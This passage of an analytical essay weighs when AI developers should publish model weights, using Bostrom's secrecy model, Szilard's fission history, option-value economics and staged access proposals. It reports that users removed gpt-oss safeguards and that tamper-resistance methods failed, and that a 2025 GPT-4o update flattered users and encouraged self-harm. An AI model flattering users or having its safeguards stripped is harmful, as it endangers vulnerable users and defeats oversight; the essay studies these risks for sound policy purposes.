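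Closing also favours large organisations over small ones, as a simple model of Bostrom's shows. Suppose that building an AI takes k further ideas, that each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate r per year, and that the researchers work independently. After y years, a group of n researchers has found all k ideas with probability

(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

If r × y = 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, a group of ten is about 7 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are missing. Each idea a leading developer publishes reduces k for everybody, while each new idea it withholds after closing raises k for outsiders. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out theft and distillation. But it explains why Aschenbrenner and Brooks could agree that closing puts outsiders at a disadvantage and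 disagree only about whether this is good.

### When others keep publishing

A developer that closes alone withholds only its own contribution. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, ran into this problem in 1939 when he asked Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris to hold back its neutron results. He also persuaded physicists at Columbia University to delay theirs. The French published anyway. According to Weart, they doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, feared losing credit and the funding that came with it, and wrongly believed that the news was already out in America. Columbia then published too. The French estimate of the number of neutrons convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments.

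Szilard argued that Columbia should stay silent even if the French didn't, because it would then know Joliot's results without Joliot knowing Columbia's. Closed AI developers benefit in the same way today, since they can use everything that DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes. This helps the developer but does not keep a dangerous method from anyone else.

Secrecy about fission research began to work in the United States when nearly everyone joined. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Scientists agreed partly because German troops were overrunning France. AI has no equivalent editors because companies publish on their own websites, and many have a commercial reason to release. A developer that closes alone also loses users to those that stay open, as Meta's loss of business to Chinese models suggests. Those users may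 end up with models that have weaker safeguards.

Rivals can also learn from silence. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that the West was secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume Soviet research (Scientific Russia, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*). On 28 September that year, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to restart work on uranium.

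Kovalchuk and colleagues point out that Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb projects since autumn 1941, so Stalin might have acted without Flyorov's letter. They estimate that the stolen information shortened the Soviet project by about a year. All three work at the institute that led that project, and may be inclined to credit its scientists over the spies. If they are right, the Soviet Union learned from the absence of papers that a bomb was worth pursuing, and got the details by theft and by its own research.

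An AI company that sells its best model reveals little by not publishing, because anyone can try the product. Competitors learned more from OpenAI's announcement of o1 than they could have from the absence of a paper. They would learn more from silence if a company stopped releasing models but kept hiring researchers and buying chips. Rivals might take this as a sign of a breakthrough and speed up, shrinking the lead that closing was meant to protect. Publishing test results would not necessarily calm them. Bostrom cites a simple model in which developers take more risks, on average, when they know more about one another's capabilities.

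## How should a developer decide on a release that cannot be undone?

A developer should hold back a model's weights as long as waiting could teach it something that would change its decision, unless others are about to release an equivalent model anyway. This rule comes from environmental economics and is easy to write as a formula, but it is much harder to apply because nobody has measured most of the quantities in it. Several developers who follow it can also end up publishing a model that each would have preferred to hold back. Most practical proposals therefore try to postpone releasing the weights by first offering the model in forms the developer can withdraw.

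### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. The owner of a valley can wait until next year to build a dam, but can't restore the valley once it is flooded. If the owner will know more about the valley's value next year, they should be slower to build than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open quasi-option value, or often just option value.

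Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument by comparing two ways of planning. An owner can decide today what to do in both of two periods, using the average of what might happen. Or the owner can decide today only about the first period and choose again once the uncertainty has gone. The gain from choosing again is

E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]),

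where E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gain can't be negative, because an owner who waits for the information can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Waiting has this value only if the owner can postpone the decision and learns something in the meantime. Delay gains nothing if no new information can resolve the uncertainty, according to *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis.

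In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anybody builds. AI developers can rely on this only partly. They can test a model before releasing it and watch what happens with other companies' models, but they learn how criminals would use their own model mainly by letting people use it. If publishing the weights were the only way to find out, the developer would learn very little by waiting.

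### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose between publishing the weights now and waiting one period. Publishing now brings a benefit b during the first period. The model has probability p of being harmful, and at the end of the first period everyone learns whether it is. If it is harmful and its weights are already public, publishing them causes a loss L. If it is harmless, its public weights bring a further benefit B from the second period on.

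If the developer could take the weights back, it should publish whenever b is positive, since it could collect b and withdraw the model before any harm occurred. Since it can't, its expected results are

publish now: b + (1 − p)B − pL

wait, then publish only if harmless: (1 − p)B

B does not affect the comparison, so publishing now is better only if b is greater than pL. The table uses the invented values b = 10, p = 0.1, L = 200 and B = 100.

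| Decision | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, if release were reversible | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Publish now, irreversibly | 110 | −190 | 80 |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer would do better by waiting than by publishing at once, because waiting avoids an expected harm of 20 and gives up a benefit of 10. If it asked only whether publishing does more good than harm on average, it would publish at once, because the expected net benefit of 80 is well above zero.

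The example assumes that waiting one period would reveal any real danger. If waiting would reveal it only with probability q, and the developer would otherwise publish the harmful model, the comparison is between b and q × pL. With these numbers, waiting is better only if q is more than one half. A developer that expects to learn little from another three months of the same tests therefore has a weak reason to wait.

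The answer also depends heavily on p. If p is 0.04 instead of 0.1, the expected harm falls to 8 and the developer should publish. Experts could easily disagree about p by more than that. The OECD describes a similar problem in a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For a developer, too, better estimates of the harm and the benefit may be more useful than a more refined theory of waiting.

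### When others may publish anyway

Now suppose that somebody else will publish an equivalent model by the second period with probability s. If they do, the harm occurs whatever the developer decides, so its own release adds an expected harm of only (1 − s)pL. It should publish now if

b > (1 − s)pL.

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 20 when s is 0, 15 when s is 0.25 and 10 when s is 0.5, so waiting is better until s passes 0.5.

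This test assumes that the rival's release comes too late to provide the first-period benefit. If the rival would publish at the same time, users would get b from the rival's model too, and the developer's own release would add only (1 − s)b. Both sides of the comparison then shrink by the same factor, so the developer is back to comparing b with pL. "Somebody else will do it" is a good reason to publish only if the developer's release provides a benefit that the other release wouldn't.

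The size of s also depends on how long the developer plans to wait. Going by most of the lags measured in 2026, an open-weight model will match a commercially available closed model within three to eight months. So s is close to one over two years and may be close to zero over a few weeks. A developer could reasonably wait two months for a safety test and still see little point in withholding the same model for two years.

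Something goes wrong when every developer reasons this way. Suppose that five developers have equivalent models and use the same numbers. Each of them has four rivals. If each rival has a 16 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of the four will publish is

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.502.

That is just enough to make the developer publish, although it thinks each rival will probably hold back. The other four reason in the same way, so all five publish. If the later releases add little to the first, the expected result for the world is 80, compared with 90 if all five had waited.

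Waiting can be just as stable, because if each developer is confident that the others will hold back, s is near zero and each does best to hold back too. The same models and harms can therefore lead all developers to wait or all to release, depending on what they expect of one another. A developer raises s for all its competitors by announcing a release date in advance, and lowers it by making a believable promise to wait.

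Developers often make this argument by comparing a new model with those already available. As a test, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Within weeks of OpenAI's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each release becomes part of the standard for judging the next one. If the rule allows each new model to add 5 percent to the existing risk, ten releases in a row can add 63 percent without any of them breaking it.

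A developer that holds back alone may also achieve little. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, describes an example from 2025. Anthropic said that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. That summer, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability tests. Those tests measured general capability rather than the risks Anthropic had tested for, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but nobody had to show that before DeepSeek published it.

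Governments can set rules for every developer at once, which a single developer can't. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should test open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. He points out that bans on guns and on child sexual abuse material are also imperfect, yet governments still consider them worthwhile. Most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and a ban can reach both. The failed recalls of earlier models suggest that he is right that a ban would work on casual users and companies, but too hopeful about a small group that prepares in advance. He concedes that companies and customers abroad are a harder problem, and proposes cooperating with China and making safety tests a condition of selling in the American market.

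### Whom withholding delays

A single value of s hides differences between the people who want the model. Commey divides them into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute while a model is closed. Opportunists will misuse a model only if it is easy to get. Defenders include people who maintain software or protect networks, often with little money.

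Withholding delays each group by a different amount. In Commey's framework, if a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ and would gain an ability worth q from the model, then publishing it adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected ability t years later. The exponential factor is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and he sets q at 1.10 and 0.95. After one year, publishing has then added about 0.43 to what these adversaries can do and 0.47 to what defenders can do. Opportunists find hardly any substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value of the model.

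The comparison goes the other way in another of Commey's cases, where defenders find substitutes quickly (at a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2). Publishing then adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' ability as to the defenders'. So the claim that "withholding only hurts the good people" may be true of some models but not others, depending on who can get substitutes.

If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one can't take away the state's capability, but may leave defenders worse equipped. Commey concludes that withholding is then justified only if it prevents enough harm from other people to outweigh the disadvantage to defenders.

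He also adds a one-time irreversibility cost for any policy that makes weights public. It covers only the expected losses from the weights being permanently available. He counts everyday misuse separately, as a continuing cost. In his normalised units, the irreversibility cost is 0.38 for weights published with safeguards and 0.52 for weights published with minimal restrictions. For hosted models, he sets it to zero in the baseline but above zero in other runs, since thieves may break into the provider or a government may take control of it.

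Commey's calculations rank policies by what is good for society, but a company may rank them differently. Suppose the company in the two-period example receives the whole benefit of 10 but bears only a quarter of any harm. It compares 10 with 5 and publishes, although society would do better if it waited. A company that sells access has the opposite bias, because withholding the weights protects its revenue even if doing so makes nobody safer. Either company can cite safety or the public benefit to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

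### A head start for defenders

Between publishing and withholding lies what Commey calls a defender-first window. The developer gives the model to selected defenders and publishes the weights after a time τ. The head start works only if the defenders finish putting their protection in place before τ is over and before an adversary finds a substitute. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, the probability of success is

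μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's worked case, μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year early-access window has about a 0.11 probability of success. A longer window hardly helps, because even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine.

In his baseline, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about a year. By the same formula, a four-month window succeeds about half the time, and a window of 1.72 years succeeds 72 percent of the time. These figures are for one typical defender and leave out faulty repairs and the chance that a selected defender leaks the model.

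He then scores four policies by their total benefits and costs over time. Higher scores are better, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

| Policy | Baseline score |
|---|---|
| Defenders first, then publish with safeguards after 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Publish at once with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 |
| Publish at once with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

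This ranking is not evidence about any real model, because Commey assumed the inputs instead of measuring them. The first two policies are also nearly tied. He capped the window at two years and warns against reading the 1.72-year window, which is close to that cap, as a recommendation.

He tested how much his assumptions mattered by repeating the comparison with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, restricted access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the range of inputs he allows, so they are not probabilities either. Restricted access came first in 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrowed the range and 32.3 percent when he widened it. The estimated benefits of openness affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes.

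Commey lists the measurements needed before a calculation like this could settle a real case, including how long defenders take to get from access to a working repair. He proposes that developers tie the end of a window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than a date. A developer should also write down what would make it reconsider, such as a new foreign release or a sharp fall in the cost of running the model. This advice is sensible whatever the inputs are. However, his framework covers one laboratory with a finished model, so it doesn't solve the problem of the five developers above.

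### Adaptation buffers

People without access to the model can also benefit from a head start. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes using all the time between a frontier model's arrival and the wide availability of equivalent models as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and teaching operators of power grids and other infrastructure about the attacks to expect. Many of these measures do not involve AI.

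The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability keeps falling, so governments that wanted to keep an ability from criminals forever would have to restrict smaller computers every year. Toner thinks that would require invasive surveillance and still fail, so she accepts delay as useful but rejects permanent restriction as a goal. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related argument that controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm a capability does at a given level of spread.

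Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide access to an ability, for example by keeping new frontier models closed for a time, or researchers can forecast the ability earlier. If open models trail closed ones by four months, and researchers use tests to forecast a dangerous ability a year before it first appears, society has sixteen months to prepare instead of four.

Adaptation can give a developer a reason to wait even if s is one. In the two-period example, a developer that is certain a rival will publish next period should publish now if nobody would use the extra period to prepare, because its release adds no harm. If defenders would prepare, and this cuts the harm from 200 to 80, waiting reduces the expected harm by 0.1 × 120 = 12, which is more than the benefit of 10 that the developer gives up.

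Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together. There would be no buffer at all if someone found a way to make an already public model much more dangerous. Her argument concerns misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Taking the reversible steps first

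In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss. A developer that offers a model as a service before publishing the weights can find such faults while it can still correct them.

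Hosted access also partly solves the problem that Hanemann's assumption raises, because the developer can learn from real use without publishing anything. Several other kinds of access fall between an ordinary hosted service and public weights.

| Form of access | Can the developer withdraw it? | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model for selected defenders | Yes | Which weaknesses they find and how fast they repair them |
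| Hosted model for everyone | Yes | What ordinary and malicious users try to do |
| Customers train the model further on the developer's machines | Yes | What the model can do once others adapt it |
| Researchers study it in a closed environment | Yes | Faults that its own staff missed |
| Vetted researchers download the weights | Only if every copy stays with them | What researchers find and choose to report |
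| Anyone downloads the weights | No | Only what others publish or report |

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which the better a developer has shown a model to be safe, the more open the model becomes. Most models could remain public. For a frontier model that passes a set safety threshold but is useful to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive data. They also suggest sandboxes, closed environments where researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights.

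Sandboxes are clearly better than sending weights to approved recipients if a developer wants to be able to recall a model. LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had approved each recipient. A leak from a patient database may expose only one patient's records, but one leaked copy of a model's weights exposes the whole model.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, describes its version of the gradual approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would start with hosted access for a limited group, then open a monitored service to everyone. It could later publish the weights, though it says the stages do not have to end in publication. Along the way, selected defenders could train the model further on the company's machines, and vetted safety researchers could examine the model's internal workings. At each step, the company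 would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Anthropic has already tried the defender-first stage in Project Glasswing, where it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations before releasing it to the public, so that they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines compares this with telling a software company about a flaw privately, so that it can release a fix before anyone announces the flaw.

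Thinking Machines first applied its approach to its own early models, which were not at the frontier. It published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, and the company also tested versions of both models that it had trained not to refuse harmful requests. Those versions were no more capable on dangerous tasks than other open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. OpenAI used the same comparison for gpt-oss, and the baseline changes as new open-weight models are released. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get nearer the frontier.

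It also admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping. Without such conditions, releasing in stages does little to help a developer change course. Moonshot kept to its eleven-day schedule for Kimi K3 despite what evaluators had found about the model's safeguards, whereas OpenAI watched for misuse throughout GPT-2's 264-day release. The length of the wait matters less than whether findings during it could have changed the decision.

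A low rate of misuse during a hosted trial can also be misleading, because criminals who know that the company monitors its service may wait for the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning to publish may not want to restrict further training on its own machines very tightly, since it would then learn less about realistic misuse. Looser restrictions, however, would allow more misuse during the trial.

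Researchers are also working on ways to give people most of a model while keeping control of the rest. A split deployment runs part of the model on the user's machine and part on the developer's. This is slow, because the two parts have to keep exchanging data, and nobody knows how well it would protect the private part of a very large model. Another idea is to make the model run only on approved hardware, but Casper and colleagues think this could be useful in niche applications at best.

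### How well built-in safeguards last

A developer could publish sooner if it could make the weights themselves safe. So far, most safeguards have not lasted once others had the weights. Filters that check a model's answers are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not much more durable. Thinking Machines does not count refusals as a lasting safeguard for open weights. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, users published hundreds of versions without its safeguards.

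Some researchers have designed training methods to make models resist such changes. Casper and colleagues found that these methods held up much worse in other teams' tests than their designers had reported. The versions that resisted longer usually made the model worse at ordinary tasks. They think it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. Teaching a model something new is harder than getting it to use knowledge that its developer trained it to conceal. In several experiments, this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, with little effect on their other abilities. In one, it took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. Another group tried a filter on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.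 Casper and colleagues think the details of the method may explain the different results, but developers seldom publish enough about their filtering to check.

Filtering seems to last best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for general habits such as abusive language or for very narrow topics. It is uncertain whether filtering can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Thinking Machines hopes that biology is easier, since many dangerous details come from particular experiments that a model can't work out. It calls this an open question, because a sufficiently capable model might deduce what the filter removed. A filtered model may also be able to use the missing information if it gets it from elsewhere.

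Safeguards that experts can remove may still stop opportunists. Commey's baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of legitimate defensive work by 13 percent. Those figures are guesses, but they are why publishing with safeguards scores much better in his table than publishing with minimal restrictions, even though he assumes that sophisticated adversaries gain equally from both. A developer estimating p and L should therefore assume that its safeguards are gone if it fears a skilled group, and that many of them remain if it fears large numbers of casual users.

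Testing a model without its safeguards is the obvious way to estimate the first kind of risk, but few developers of open models have reported doing it. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had tested it this way before release. Inkling's developer has since done the same.

A developer has to filter the training data before the main training run and may not find out until the end that the filtering failed. Fixing it could mean retraining the model from scratch. A company that may want to publish a model's weights therefore has to start preparing before training begins.
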